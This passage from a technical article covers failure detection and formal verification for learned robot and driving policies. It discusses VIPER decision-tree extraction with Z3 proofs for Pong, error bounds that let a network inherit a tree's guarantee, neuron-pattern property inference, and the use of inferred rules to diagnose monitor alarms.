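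A learned failure detector uses such recordings to create the score. For a VLA, engineers can train a small classifier on the hidden states from successful and failed runs, then calibrate its output in the same way. Unlike a probe, the detector needs no list of predicates, but it may learn shortcuts. Successful runs end when the task is done, while failed runs often continue until time runs out, so a detector could appear accurate just by tracking how much time has passed. To guard against this, researchers can compare runs at equal elapsed times and test the detector on tasks it wasn't trained on.

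A monitor that only checks for unusual responses may miss some failures. When π0.5 ignored the instruction and went for the usual object in experiments by Jiang and colleagues, both its movement and the scene were familiar. The policy's hidden layers contain the identity of the named object, so a detector trained on outcomes is more likely to catch such failures, but only if its training data include them.

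### What engineers can prove

An alarm during deployment concerns one moment in one run. To prove that a policy meets a requirement in every allowed state, engineers need a policy simple enough to analyse. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to choose the actions and deploys it in place of the network.

Their algorithm, VIPER, trains the tree much as Kohler and colleagues trained their student policies, with the network supplying the correct action for each state the tree reaches. It also gives more weight to states where a bad action would be costly. The weight of a state *s* is

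$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V* is the future reward if the network stays in control and *Q* is the future reward if it first takes action *a*. This keeps the trees small. For a perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while a similar algorithm that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues proved that a 31-node tree never loses a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. They showed that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, and repeating this argument covers a game of any length. Because the tree takes a fixed action in each leaf and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, the claim can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

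Bastani and colleagues gave the negation of the requirement to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. Z3 found a counterexample, although the tree had earned a perfect score in ordinary play. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They added a node with a safer action for that region, and Z3 then proved that no counterexample remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

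The original network did not have this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether the network has others. The proof applies only to the repaired tree and depends on the model of the game. For a cart that balances a pole, their safety proof covers the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the motion.

Larger robots need larger trees. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes. It earned a reward of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it. A person can trace the rules behind any one action, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, but can't work through such a deep tree unaided. The camera car's tree would depend on an estimate of *d* and μ, and so would any proof about the car's real position.

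If the network stays in control, a proof about a tree carries over only with a bound on how much their actions can differ. Suppose a verified controller sets the car's sideways velocity to −*d*, in metres per second, every 0.1 s. The network's command differs from this by an error *e*ₜ, so

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + 0.1\,(-d_t + e_t) = 0.9\,d_t + 0.1\,e_t$$

If the error never exceeds 0.3 m/s in either direction, a car that starts within 0.3 m of the centre stays within 0.3 m, so the network meets a 0.5 m requirement. An average error of 0.05 m/s would not guarantee this, because a long series of large errors on unusual images could still push the car out of its lane.

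Such a bound must hold for every image the camera could produce, so it may be as hard to prove as the requirement itself. Wang and colleagues' trees are further from a guarantee than VIPER's, because they predict neuron responses instead of actions. Their fit is also measured by variance, which doesn't bound the largest error.

Engineers can sometimes prove a rule about the network directly. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find on/off patterns of neurons that guarantee a property of the output. Suppose a toy policy's steering command is 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂, where each neuron outputs zero when off and a positive number when on. If *h*₁ is on and *h*₂ is off, the command is always positive. Both conditions are necessary, since the command can't be positive when *h*₁ is off, and it can be negative when both are on (*h*₁ = 0.1 and *h*₂ = 1 give −1.7).

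A monitor can check this rule exactly, because the neuron responses are available even when the state isn't. It can use the rule to predict how the car will steer, but not to determine where the car is or whether steering that way is safe. Formal proofs may also be infeasible for large networks. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool for inferring such properties, includes an initial study of vision-language models and leaves a deeper one to future work.

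### What a rule adds to an alarm

An alarm from a box monitor indicates that a response is unusual but not why. An inferred rule could help an engineer find the cause faster. If most alarms come with the rule "*d* > 0.04 ∧ μ > 0.06", the engineer can recreate those positions in a simulator and check whether the policy drives badly there. If the alarms come with many different rules, a camera fault may be more likely.

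The rule is less suitable for choosing an emergency action. If a monitor infers the wrong side of the lane in one alarm out of five, a fallback that steers towards the supposed centre would make the situation worse in those cases. Slowing down and stopping doesn't depend on knowing the side, so it is safer unless an independent estimate confirms the inferred side.

Rules may also be least reliable when an alarm sounds, because the response classifier returns a rule even for a response far outside the range of its data. A monitor should therefore first check whether the response is within that range, and mark the rule as unreliable if it isn't. This check would not catch false rules for responses within the range.

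Researchers could test whether the inferred rules help enough to justify the extra work by measuring how often and how quickly engineers find the cause of an alarm with and without them. This test would include the controls that the steering study lacked.
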